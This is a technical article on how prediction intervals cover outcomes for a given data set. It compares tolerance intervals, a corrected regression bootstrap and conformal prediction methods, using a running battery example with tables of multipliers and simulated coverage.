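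The stricter thresholds make it more likely that a published interval has roughly its nominal coverage. But they would remove prediction intervals from most small meta-analyses, and readers might then rely on the confidence interval for the mean, which does not describe variation between settings. For small meta-analyses, it seems better to publish the prediction interval with a confidence interval for τ, an addition that *Report tau or exp(tau)* recommends. In the COVID-19 example, the interval for τ would show readers that the heterogeneity could be negligible or very large.

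## Intervals that promise coverage for the data in hand

In a small meta-analysis, a method with correct average coverage can still produce an interval that contains only half of the true effects. One remedy is to widen the intervals until low coverage becomes rare, which controls the distribution of conditional coverage and not only its mean.

### At least 95%, or 95% on average

According to the encyclopedia biography *Wilks, S. S*, Samuel Wilks introduced tolerance limits after the quality-control engineer Walter Shewhart asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. Wilks's 1941 paper on the subject gave limits for a normal population that would, in a phrase Tian and colleagues quote, "include on the average" a chosen share of it. These limits form the ordinary prediction interval, for which E[C(D)] equals the chosen share.

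Proschan imagines the battery engineer asking for something stronger, an interval that contains at least 80% of the batteries with 95% confidence. The requirement is now

Pr(C(D) ≥ p) = confidence,

where p is the share, here 80%. Proschan called both kinds of limits tolerance limits, but the term now usually means the stronger kind. When p is the nominal level, the confidence is the guarantee level.

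For the 30 batteries, the 95% prediction interval runs from 5.65 to 9.39. An interval that contains at least 95% of the batteries with 95% confidence runs from about 5.23 to 9.81. Proschan's version has to contain only at least 80% of them, so it is narrower than the prediction interval, running from about 6.02 to 9.02.

The 95% confidence is still a property of the method. Standards Malaysia's *Statistical Interpretation of Data* (2010), which adopts an international standard, defines it as the long-run proportion of intervals, built in the same way, that include at least the specified share. The engineer can't tell whether the interval from 5.23 to 9.81 is one of the 95% that do.

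### The cost for a normal sample

The multiplier k of s for a tolerance interval is easiest to derive when the mean μ is known, a case that Proschan works through. The interval μ ± ks contains a share 2Φ(ks/σ) − 1 of the population, which is at least 95% when ks is at least 1.96σ. In 95% of samples of 10, s is at least 0.608σ, so k has to be 1.96/0.608, or about 3.22.

When the mean is unknown, the interval may also be off-centre. *Tolerance Limits for a Normal Distribution* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1946) gives a good approximation for this case. It replaces 1.96 with the half-width of an interval that contains 95% of a standard normal population when its centre is off by one standard error, 1/√n. For n = 10 this half-width is 2.054, so k = 2.054/0.608 = 3.38. One standard error is the right error to assume because coverage depends mainly on the squared error in the centre, which averages one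 squared standard error.

The tolerance factor in NIST's *Reference Tables* (2019) is 3.379, compared with 2.372 for the prediction interval, so the tolerance interval is 42% wider. Most of the extra width protects against samples in which s is too small. If σ were known, the same guarantee would add only 11%.

The table below compares the multipliers at other sample sizes. The tolerance factors up to n = 20 come from NIST, and the last two come from the Wald and Wolfowitz formula.

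| Sample size n | 95% prediction interval, multiple of s | Tolerance interval for 95% of the population with 95% confidence, multiple of s | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.562 | 37.674 | 142% |
| 5 | 3.041 | 5.079 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.372 | 3.379 | 42% |
| 20 | 2.145 | 2.752 | 28% |
| 100 | 1.994 | 2.233 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.963 | 2.036 | 4% |

The extra width of these intervals shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as does the spread of conditional coverage. With five observations, as in many meta-analyses, the extra width would be 67% even if researchers could measure every true effect without error.

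With 10 observations, the tolerance interval is usually much wider than necessary. In more than half of samples, it contains over 99.5% of the population. On average, it is about 68% longer than the range that holds the central 95% of the population, while the prediction interval is 18% longer. The guarantee also doesn't limit how low coverage can fall in the other 5% of samples. In about one sample in 100, the tolerance interval covers less than 88% of the population.

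The stated confidence for all these factors holds only if the population is normal. For a continuous distribution of unknown shape, the simplest interval runs from the smallest observation to the largest. With 39 observations, this interval contains 95% of the population on average, but it has only a 59% chance of containing at least 95%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 93 observations.

### Guarantee levels in regression

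*Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* extends the idea to linear regression with errors of unknown shape. Zhang and Politis require that, as the sample grows, conditional coverage converges to the nominal level and the share of data sets whose intervals reach that level converges to a guarantee level the forecaster chooses. The first requirement excludes methods that sometimes return the whole number line and otherwise return an empty set.

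The ordinary residual bootstrap meets only the first requirement. It fits the regression, then resamples the residuals to create new data sets and future outcomes. It refits the model to each new data set and records the prediction error. The 95th percentile of the absolute errors is the interval's half-width.

Zhang and Politis tested this method on a regression with 15 coefficients and normal errors, predicting the outcome for one fixed new case. The nominal level was 95%.

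| Sample size n | Data sets with at least 95% conditional coverage | Coverage that a quarter of data sets fall below | Coverage that 15% of data sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 91.0% | 95.6% |
| 400 | 36.6% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 1,600 | 42.6% | 94.3% | 95.7% |

They prove that the first of these percentages tends to 50%. In large samples, the gap between the interval's true conditional coverage and the bootstrap's estimate of it is approximately normal with mean zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. (The 68% figure for known σ was higher because errors in the interval's centre were the only source of variation.)

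In smaller samples, coverage is also too low on average, partly because least-squares residuals tend to be smaller than the true errors. This shortfall shrinks like 1/n and the spread of coverage like 1/√n, so the guarantee level should approach 50% at a rate of about 1/√n. In the simulation, the guarantee level is 26.4 points below 50% with 100 observations, 13.4 with 400 and 7.4 with 1,600, so each fourfold increase in n roughly halves the gap, as expected.

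Coverage errors can be small even when the guarantee level is low. With 1,600 observations, most intervals have less than 95% coverage, but three-quarters have at least 94.3%.

An existing variant of the bootstrap computes each residual from a regression that leaves out that observation, which makes the residuals larger. In the same simulation, its guarantee levels were 80.6%, 64.2% and 54.4%. The variant corrects the bias in small samples, but its guarantee level also falls towards 50%, and the forecaster can't choose that level.

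### The corrected bootstrap

If the forecaster knew how much the bootstrap might overstate its coverage, raising the nominal level by that amount would be enough. Zhang and Politis derive a formula for the variance of the error, but it contains quantities that are hard to estimate, such as the density of the errors. They therefore simulate the overstatement:

1. Fit the regression and compute the residuals, centred so that they average zero.
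2. Run the ordinary residual bootstrap, keep the absolute prediction errors, and find the unadjusted half-width, their 95th percentile.
3. Draw a new set of n errors from the residuals, use them to build a new data set, and refit the regression.
4. Find the share of these n errors that are no larger than the unadjusted half-width. This is roughly the coverage a forecaster with the simulated data would expect.
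5. Simulate many future outcomes from the original fit, and find the share that lie within the same half-width of the refitted prediction (after a small adjustment for the average of the drawn errors). This is the coverage the forecaster would get.
6. Subtract the share in step 5 from the share in step 4 to get the overstatement.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 many times, and find the overstatement that the simulated data sets stay within at the chosen guarantee level, for example in 85% of cases.
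8. Add this amount to 95%, and use that higher percentile of the errors from step 2 as the half-width.

For errors with a symmetric distribution, the paper's variance formula simplifies, and the standard deviation of the overstatement is about √(0.95 × 0.05/n), or 0.218/√n, the usual standard error of a proportion estimated from n observations. Error in the fitted line does not affect this result at this order, just as error in the centre did not for the two-sided normal interval. With 400 observations and an 85% guarantee level, the adjustment is about 1.1 percentage points, so the interval uses the 96.1th percentile.

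The corresponding figure for the normal interval was 0.162/√n, so dropping the normal assumption makes the adjustment about a third larger in large samples.

Zhang and Politis tested the corrected bootstrap in a second run of the same regression, with a nominal level of 95% and a target guarantee level of 85%. They tried ordinary and leave-one-out residuals, each with normal errors and with Laplace errors, which have heavier tails. Each entry is the share of data sets with at least 95% conditional coverage.

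| Sample size n | Uncorrected, normal errors | Corrected, normal errors | Corrected with leave-one-out residuals, normal errors | Corrected, Laplace errors | Corrected with leave-one-out residuals, Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.3% | 93.0% | 99.9% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 19.3% | 90.9% | 99.7% | 83.7% | 97.3% |
| 400 | 34.4% | 87.9% | 96.0% | 82.3% | 93.4% |
| 800 | 42.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
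| 1,600 | 44.3% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 82.4% | 86.0% |

The correction with ordinary residuals comes close to its target with 400 or more observations, though it falls two or three points short with Laplace errors. The leave-one-out version overshoots, and with 50 observations and normal errors, at least three-quarters of its intervals have 99.9% coverage or more. Differences of a few points mean little, because the uncorrected bootstrap's guarantee level with 100 observations was 23.6% in the first run and 19.3% in the second.

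The coverage figures also give a rough estimate of how much the correction widens the intervals. With normal errors and ordinary residuals, it raises the coverage of a typical interval from 92.5% to 97.8% with 100 observations, from 94.3% to 96.2% with 400, and from 94.8% to 95.6% with 1,600. On the normal curve, these increases correspond to intervals about 29%, 9% and 4% wider. With 100 observations, much of the extra width makes up for the ordinary bootstrap interval being too narrow.

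The theory assumes that the linear model is correct and that the errors are independent with the same distribution. The guarantee is only approximate in finite samples, unlike that of a normal tolerance interval. Conformal intervals can have similar guarantees without the assumption of a regression model.

### When a guarantee is worth its width

If a forecaster uses each data set to predict only one observation, a guarantee about coverage for the data in hand adds little, because the long-run success rate is the average coverage. With 10 observations, the prediction interval contains the new observation 95% of the time and the tolerance interval about 99% of the time. A forecaster who wants 99% can use a 99% prediction interval, for which Proschan's multiplier is 3.409, almost the same as the tolerance factor of 3.379.

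The case for a guarantee is much stronger when one interval is used for many observations. Suppose the engineer measures 10 batteries and uses the 95% prediction interval to set limits for the next 1,000. On average over all possible samples, 50 batteries will fall outside the limits. But one sample in 20 gives an interval with less than 83% coverage, and then the engineer should expect more than 170 outside. Applying the limits to more batteries won't average this error away, because the limits stay the same. With the tolerance interval, only one sample in 20 leads to an expected number above 50.

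A forecaster may want one interval to contain all of the next few observations. *Constructing Statistical Intervals Assuming a Normal Distribution Using Simple Tabulations*, a textbook chapter, gives factors for intervals that contain all of the next 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. Dividing the 5% chance of failure equally among the observations gives an upper limit on the factor. For a sample of 10, the factor is at most 3.41 for the next five observations and 3.87 for the next ten. It keeps growing with the number of observations because a single miss counts as failure. A tolerance interval makes more sense for a production run of thousands, where a few misses are acceptable.

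In regression, the guarantee from the corrected bootstrap applies to one new case at a time. If an analyst predicts 50 new cases from the same fit, each interval has roughly an 85% chance of reaching its nominal coverage, but the chance that all 50 do may be much lower. The intervals also share residuals, so a data set that makes one too narrow will probably make many too narrow.

When the guarantee makes an interval too wide to use, the forecaster can choose to cover a smaller share of the population. With 10 observations, the NIST factor for covering at least 90% of the population with 95% confidence is 2.839, which makes the interval 20% wider than the prediction interval instead of 42%.

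The alternative is to collect more data, as Albert and Johnson did. If each measurement is cheap, this is probably the better choice, since a sample of 100 reduces the extra width of the 95% tolerance interval to 12%. Meta-analysts usually can't do this because they don't control how many studies exist.

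## The coverage of conformal intervals given the calibration data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts an interval around the predictions of any model. It does not require a normal population, as normal tolerance intervals do, or a linear model, as the corrected bootstrap does. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, the interval's conditional coverage follows an exact distribution that is the same for every model and population.

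### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the battery engineer wants to predict how many hours a battery will run from a few quick measurements, and has already run 200 batteries until they were flat. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a recipe that produces a 90% interval as follows:

1. Split the batteries at random into two groups of 100.
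2. Fit a model to the first group. Any method will do, from a straight line to a neural network.
3. Use the model to predict the running times of the second group, the calibration data, and record the absolute errors.
4. Sort the n = 100 errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at rank k, which is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up. Here that is 90.9 rounded up, or 91.
5. For a new battery, take the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

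If the 91st smallest error is 1.8 hours and the model predicts 40 hours, the interval runs from 38.2 to 41.8 hours. A poor model has larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but their coverage is no lower.

This version gives every battery the same half-width, so the intervals may cover some kinds of battery better than others. Other versions rank a different score, such as the absolute error divided by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty, and the intervals then vary in width. The results below hold for any score that the engineer chooses without looking at the calibration data.

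### The ranking argument

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the cases doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and so are batteries drawn at random from a box without replacement. Batteries from a production line whose quality is drifting aren't exchangeable.

Suppose the 100 calibration batteries and the new one are exchangeable. The model was fitted to other batteries, so its errors on these 101 are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new battery's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101, counting from the smallest. The interval contains the new running time exactly when the new error is no larger than the 91st smallest calibration error, which means its rank is at most 91. This has probability 91/101, or 90.1%.

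Unconditional coverage is k/(n + 1) when no errors are tied, and ties can only raise it. Rounding up in step 4 makes k/(n + 1) at least the nominal level, and the excess is less than 1/(n + 1). With 100 calibration cases, using the 90th smallest error, which looks more natural, would give only 89.1%. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, and the 90% interval is the whole number line.

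### The beta distribution of conditional coverage

The ranking argument averages over calibration sets, but the engineer has only one, and its 91st smallest error is the half-width of the interval for every later battery. Let F(q) be the probability that the fitted model's absolute error on a new battery is at most q. An interval with half-width q has conditional coverage F(q), so C(D) is F evaluated at the k-th smallest calibration error.

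The engineer doesn't know F. But if the errors have a continuous distribution, F turns each one into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, because by definition 30% of errors fall below the point where F is 0.3, and so on. If the cases are also independent, C(D) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, whatever F is. It is at most c exactly when at least k of those numbers are at most c, so

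Pr(C(D) ≤ c) = Pr(Binomial(n, c) ≥ k).

This is the beta distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the ranking argument, and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/[(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

Vovk connected this result to conformal prediction in 2012, but the mathematics goes back to Wilks's tolerance limits. For example, the interval from the smallest to the largest of 39 observations contains 95% of a population on average, and its conditional coverage has a Beta(38, 2) distribution. Hulsman proves that when errors can tie, conditional coverage is at least as high as the beta distribution implies. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026), a version of the result also holds for cases that are exchangeable but not independent. As the test set grows, the share of test cases inside the intervals then converges to a random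 value with the same beta distribution.

The table gives the consequences for a 90% interval.

| Calibration cases n | Rank k | Distribution of C(D) | Mean | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Guarantee level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | Beta(28, 3) | 0.903 | 0.052 | 80.5% to 97.2% | 59% |
| 100 | 91 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.901 | 0.030 | 84.8% to 94.5% | 55% |
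| 1,000 | 901 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.900 | 0.009 | 88.4% to 91.5% | 51% |

With 30 calibration cases, Ramos and colleagues put the probability of conditional coverage below 85% at about 0.15, and below 80% at about 0.04. With 100 cases, the probability of falling below 85% is 0.055. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many cases, conditional coverage is between 88% and 92% for about 96% of calibration sets.

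Conformal intervals are more general than the normal interval, but their conditional coverage varies more. For a 95% interval in large samples, the standard deviation of C(D) is about 0.218/√n, as for the regression bootstrap, so conformal intervals need about 1.8 times as many cases to match the normal interval's spread. Split conformal prediction also needs separate cases for fitting the model.

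#### Choosing a higher rank

Because the distribution is exact, the engineer can choose k to reach any guarantee level. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) does this for classifiers by finding the lowest rank that reaches the chosen level. With 100 calibration cases, a 95% chance of at least 90% conditional coverage requires the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st, which raises unconditional coverage to 95.0%. With 1,000 cases, it requires the 916th instead of the 901st, which raises unconditional coverage to only 91.5%.

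#### When the new cases are different

The beta distribution describes coverage for new cases from the same population as the calibration data. Suppose the errors are normal and the calibration set is very large, so that the half-width is 1.645 standard deviations. If a change in the factory then makes the errors 20% larger, coverage falls from 90% to 83%, and more calibration data from before the change won't help. Ramos and colleagues treat this kind of shift as a transformation of the beta distribution, since it maps each possible value of C(D) to a new one. Dependence among the calibration cases instead changes the distribution of the ranked errors. They prove that in either case the average coverage differs from k/(n + 1) by no more than the Wasserstein distance between the real distribution of conditional coverage and the beta distribution, which is the average distance that probability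 has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

### Measuring coverage on a finite test set

To measure C(D), the engineer could run more batteries and count how many fall inside their intervals. As with simulated futures, the count is binomial for any one interval rule. Because C(D) has a beta distribution over repeated calibration sets, the count's overall distribution is a mixture of the two, called a beta-binomial distribution. With m test cases, the variance of the measured coverage is the variance of C(D) multiplied by 1 + (n + 1)/m. For a 90% interval, the standard deviation of the measured coverage, in percentage points, is:

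| Calibration cases | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Suppose a 90% interval covers only 86% of 1,000 test cases. With 100 calibration cases, that coverage is 1.3 standard deviations below the mean and no cause for concern. With 1,000 calibration cases, it is three standard deviations below, and something is probably wrong.

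Angelopoulos and Bates use the same distribution to check whether a program computes the intervals correctly. They shuffle a pool of cases many times, each time using the first n cases for calibration and the rest for testing, and record the share of test cases inside their intervals. The average over R shuffles should be close to k/(n + 1), with a standard error equal to the standard deviation in the table divided by √R. The program needs to compute the errors only once, because a test case is inside its interval exactly when its error is no larger than the chosen calibration error.

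With 100 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and 100 shuffles, the standard error of the average coverage is 0.31 percentage points. A program that mistakenly used the 90th smallest error would average 89.1% coverage instead of 90.1%, which is about three standard errors too low. With 1,000 shuffles, the gap would be about ten standard errors.

This test can only find mistakes in the calibration step. The result of each shuffle depends only on which ranks end up in the calibration set, so a correct program passes with any pool that has no ties, even one that contains the batteries used to fit the model. It would also pass if future batteries were quite different, so checking the assumptions requires fresh data.

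We can also use fresh data to estimate the conditional coverage of a particular interval rule. Zwart fixes the rule and applies it to a separate audit set, where the number of intervals that contain the true value is exactly binomial. If 460 of 500 audit batteries fall inside their intervals, a 95% confidence interval for the rule's conditional coverage runs from about 89% to 94%. The audit cases must not come from the calibration data, because otherwise the same errors would be used both to set the half-width and to evaluate it.

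### Methods that use every case twice

Splitting the data leaves only half of the batteries for fitting the model. Several methods avoid this by using every case both to fit models and to measure errors.

In full conformal prediction, the engineer takes each possible running time y for the new battery, adds the battery to the data as if it had run for y hours, refits the model to all n + 1 cases, and keeps y if the new battery's error is not among the largest. The ranking argument still applies because, when y is the true running time, the model is fitted to all n + 1 cases in the same way. The method requires a new fit for every candidate value, although shortcuts exist for some models.

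The jackknife+ fits the model n times, each time leaving out one case and recording the error on that case. For a new battery, the engineer subtracts each recorded error from the corresponding model's prediction to get n lower values, and adds it to get n upper values. The interval runs from a low-ranked lower value to a high-ranked upper value. CV+ does the same but leaves out one of K groups of cases, called folds, at a time, so it takes only K fits.

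Bian and Barber examined these methods in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*. The table summarises the guarantees that hold for every population. For full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, the fitting method must also ignore the order of the cases.

| Method | Model fits | Unconditional coverage is at least | Conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 1 | 1 − α | Beta distribution, or higher with ties |
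| Full conformal | One per candidate value | 1 − α | No guarantee |
| Jackknife+ | n | 1 − 2α | No guarantee |
| CV+ | K | 1 − 2α − √(2/n) | Near or above 1 − 2α for most data sets, if the folds are large |

Split conformal prediction has a guarantee because the calibration errors are independent once the model is fixed, so their percentiles converge as n grows. The errors within each fold of CV+ are independent in the same way. With the other two methods, every case helps fit the models that produce the other cases' errors, so all of the errors can be misleading at the same time.

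#### The counterexample

Bian and Barber prove that this can happen by constructing a fitting method that causes it. They divide the possible cases into many equally likely groups and number the groups around a clock face. To make a prediction for a case, the method adds up the group numbers of all the other cases, counting around the clock. If the sum lands in an arc covering slightly less than α of the face, the prediction is far too high, and otherwise it is zero.

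The other cases for a new battery are always the original data, so every new battery has the same sum. If this sum is in the bad arc, the predictions for all new batteries are absurd. Each battery in the original data has a different sum, and most of these sums are outside the arc. Most of the recorded errors are therefore ordinary, so full conformal prediction puts an interval of ordinary width around an absurd prediction, and conditional coverage is close to 0%. This happens for a share of about α of data sets, which is as often as the unconditional guarantee allows. A similar construction shows that the jackknife+ can fail in the same way.

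Under the theorem, the share of bad data sets is at least α − 6√(log n/n). For a 90% interval, this bound is positive only when n exceeds about 38,000, but it is loose, so the constructed algorithm may well fail in smaller samples too. The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every fitting method, but it isn't evidence that ordinary methods behave this way. Bian and Barber call their algorithm extremely unrealistic.

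#### The guarantee for CV+

CV+ has a guarantee for conditional coverage, but it is weak. With m cases in each fold, the probability of missing a new case is at most 2α + √(2 log(K/δ)/m) for at least a share 1 − δ of data sets. For a 90% interval with 10 folds of 100 cases, this ensures only that conditional coverage is at least 47% for 95% of data sets. With 20 folds of 5,000 cases, the lower bound rises to 75%. The factor of 2 arises because the method averages p-values across the K models, and an average of valid p-values is guaranteed to be valid only after doubling. In practice, CV+ usually has about its nominal coverage or more.

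#### Ordinary models

Bian and Barber also tested a real method, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients. They used 500 cases, a 90% nominal level and almost no penalty, with 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 explanatory variables. For each number of variables, they simulated 200 data sets and estimated the conditional coverage for each from 1,000 test cases.

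With 500 variables, the conditional coverage of full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ varied widely and was far below 90% for a large share of data sets. With 125, 250 or 1,000 variables, it stayed near 90%. Ridge regression with almost no penalty is very unstable when the number of variables is close to the number of cases, so adding or removing one case can change its predictions greatly.

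Split conformal prediction fits its model to 250 cases, so instability affects it at 250 variables. Its conditional coverage still stayed near 90%, as expected, because conditional coverage follows the same beta distribution for stable and unstable models. The coverage of CV+ was too high with 500 variables.

### What stability guarantees

These results suggested that a stable fitting method might be enough to give full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ reliable conditional coverage. Liang and Barber proved that full conformal prediction has at least nominal conditional coverage in large samples if adding one case hardly changes the model's predictions and the forecaster widens the set slightly. Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, point out that the right amount of widening depends on how stable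 the model is, which the forecaster doesn't know.

Gibbs and Candès remove the widening for penalised linear regressions in which the number of explanatory variables grows in proportion to the number of cases. Under their assumptions, the conditional coverage of full conformal prediction converges to the nominal level. They assume that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is independent of the explanatory variables, that those variables are built from independent components without heavy tails, and that the penalty stays above some fixed positive level.

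They also show that refitting with the new case matters because a model's errors are smaller on the cases it learned from than on new ones. If the forecaster fits the model once and compares a new battery's error with the errors on the original data, the interval is too narrow, and in this setting the shortfall in coverage doesn't disappear as n grows. Full conformal prediction includes the new battery in the fit, which shrinks its error in the same way as the others. In simulations, the difference was already visible with 200 cases and only 10 or 20 explanatory variables.

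The penalty assumption seems to explain the contrast with Bian and Barber's simulation. The ridge penalty in that simulation, converted to Gibbs and Candès's scale, was about 500,000 times smaller than the 0.1 in Gibbs and Candès's own simulation. Gibbs and Candès prove that a forecaster can still choose the penalty from the data, as long as the choice uses only the original cases and the penalty doesn't approach zero. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to repeat the choice for every candidate value.

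Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, covers a much wider range of models and scores. Amann assumes that leaving out one case changes a new case's score by an amount that tends to zero, and that the scores don't grow without limit as n increases. Slightly widened full conformal sets then have at least nominal conditional coverage in large samples. If the scores also have a smooth enough distribution, the widening is unnecessary and conditional coverage converges to the nominal level. The result holds for all nominal levels at once, so the forecaster can choose the level after seeing the data.

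Amann also proves that full conformal prediction, the jackknife and the jackknife+ have the same conditional coverage in the limit if the fitting method is stable and the score is the error on a case left out of the fit. A forecaster with a stable model and plenty of data therefore gains little coverage by using full conformal prediction, which takes heavy computation, instead of the jackknife, which puts one percentile of the leave-one-out errors around a single prediction.

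All of these are large-sample results, and none gives a forecaster an exact distribution for C(D) like the beta distribution. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that arrive in sequence, but its analysis of full conformal prediction still relies on stability. It quotes Liang and Barber's bound on the shortfall in conditional coverage. One part of the bound shrinks like the sampling error of a proportion, and the other is proportional to the cube root of the model's instability divided by the amount of widening. Halving the second part therefore requires one-eighth the instability or eight times the widening.

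## Coverage given the predictors or the recent past

The beta distribution describes coverage averaged over all new batteries, which can be good even when coverage is poor for some kinds of battery. Suppose half of the engineer's batteries come from a new production line and half from an old one. The model's errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 hour for the new line and 3 hours for the old one. With a large calibration set, the 95% split conformal interval has a half-width of about 4.94 hours. It contains nearly 100% of running times from the new line and 90% of those from the old one, so its average coverage is 95%.

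More calibration data won't close this gap. As the calibration set grows, the half-width approaches 4.94 hours and conditional coverage C(D) approaches 95%, but coverage for the old line approaches 90%. The ordinary regression interval does worse because it assumes that errors have the same variance everywhere. In large samples, its half-width is 4.38 hours, and it covers 86% of batteries from the old line and 93% overall.

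### Coverage at a particular x

The predictors x are whatever the forecaster knows about the new case before seeing its outcome. Coverage given the predictors is

Pr(Y ∈ PI(D, x) | X = x; θ).

This probability fixes x and averages over data sets, whereas C(D) fixes the data and averages over new cases. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's intervals could have 95% coverage overall and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients are rare enough and the intervals for older patients are right more than 95% of the time.

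Under the strong assumptions that Y depends linearly on x and the errors are normal with constant variance, the ordinary regression interval has exactly its nominal coverage at every x. Wang and Politis (2021) set out this interval in *Model-free Bootstrap and Conformal Prediction in Regression*. It uses the t distribution, as the interval for a normal sample does, with a term under the square root that grows as x moves away from the bulk of the data. Wu and Politis note that, as with the normal-sample interval, coverage is no longer exact if the errors aren't normal.

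Minimizing average interval length can also make coverage uneven. For the two production lines, the shortest intervals with 95% coverage overall have half-widths of 2.30 hours for the new line and 5.28 hours for the old one, averaging 3.79. They cover 97.9% of outcomes on the new line and 92.1% on the old one. Giving both lines 95% coverage takes half-widths of 1.96 and 5.88 hours, averaging 3.92.

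*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives a more extreme example, in which X and Y are independent standard normal variables. Because X carries no information about Y, the sensible 90% interval for Y is −1.645 to 1.645 at every x. But the smallest region of the plane that contains 90% of the (X, Y) pairs is a disc of radius 2.15. If the forecaster uses the slice of the disc at x as the interval for Y, coverage is 97% at x = 0, 56% at x = 2, and zero beyond x = 2.15, where the slice is empty.

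### Why no method can guarantee it everywhere

Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that when x is continuous, no useful method can offer conformal prediction's assumption-free guarantee at every x. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which works as follows for batteries described by their exact weight.

Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every weight, for every possible population. Take an ordinary population, any weight x, and any running time y, even a million hours. Now suppose a second population is identical except that one battery in a million weighs exactly x and runs for exactly y hours. Every battery of weight x in the second population runs for y hours, so the method's interval at x must include y for at least 95% of data sets drawn from it.

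A sample of 1,000 batteries from the second population has at most a 0.1% chance of including one of the strange batteries. Without one, it looks like a sample from the ordinary population. The method's interval at x must therefore include a million hours for at least 94.9% of samples from the ordinary population too. We can bring this figure as close to 95% as we like by making the strange batteries rarer. The same argument works for every y, so the interval at x is infinitely long with probability at least 95%.

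This holds for every population with continuous predictors, including smooth and well-behaved ones. A method can't keep its intervals short for ordinary populations and widen them only for strange ones, because it can't determine from the data which kind it has. The earlier method that returns either the whole number line or an empty set satisfies the guarantee, and no valid method is more informative.

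#### Coverage for groups

Barber and colleagues examined a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve it is to raise the overall coverage. When δ is a tenth, 99.5% intervals are enough, because they miss only 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, that tenth still has 95% coverage.

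They prove that, when the predictors are continuous, essentially nothing does better than this crude approach. If the errors are normal with constant variance, the intervals have to be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and 78% wider for groups as small as 1% of the population.

Guarantees become practical when the forecaster chooses a few groups in advance. The engineer can calibrate separately for each production line, comparing a new battery's error only with errors from its own line. The ranking argument applies within each line, so both lines get at least 95% coverage. The half-widths are about 1.96 and 5.88 hours, which makes the intervals about a fifth shorter on average than the single interval of ±4.94 hours.

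Each group then has less data. With 1,000 calibration batteries in a single group, the standard deviation of C(D) is about 0.7 percentage points. With 20 groups of 50, the standard deviation of each group's coverage is about 2.7 points. A group with fewer than 19 calibration batteries gets the whole number line as its 95% interval.

Groups can also overlap, as in "patients similar to this one". For each new case, Barber and colleagues compute the half-width needed for each sufficiently large group containing it, and use the largest. Whether the intervals are useful depends on how complicated the collection of groups is, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. For groups defined by distance from a patient, the VC dimension is the number of predictors plus one. The intervals can be nearly as short as possible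 when the VC dimension is small compared with δn. When it is at least 2n + 2, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, which also holds for exchangeable data, requires intervals as long as those needed to cover every group.

Another option is to assume that the distribution of Y changes smoothly with x, which rules out the strange batteries in the proof. Lei and Wasserman divide the predictor values into small bins, guarantee coverage within each bin, and shrink the bins as the sample grows. Under their smoothness conditions, coverage at every x approaches the nominal level. For any finite sample, the guarantee applies only to each bin as a whole, not to each x.

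### Measuring the shortfall

Since no method can guarantee coverage at every x, forecasters need a way to measure how uneven it is. A common approach is to sort test cases into clusters with similar predictors and average the gaps between each cluster's hit rate and the nominal level. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly, because small clusters have noisy hit rates and clusters that don't reflect the predictor that matters mix well-covered and badly covered cases. Another approach is to search many slices of the data for the one with the lowest coverage, but with limited data this finds a poorly covered slice by chance even when coverage is perfect.

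Braun and colleagues instead turn the question into a prediction problem:

1. Record a 1 for each test case whose outcome fell inside its interval and a 0 for each miss.
2. Train a classifier to predict these hits from the predictors x.
3. Using cases that the classifier didn't train on, compare its predictions with a constant prediction of 1 − α.

If coverage is 1 − α at every x, no classifier can do better on average than the constant prediction 1 − α. If one does, coverage differs from 1 − α at some x. Braun and colleagues call the size of the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT).

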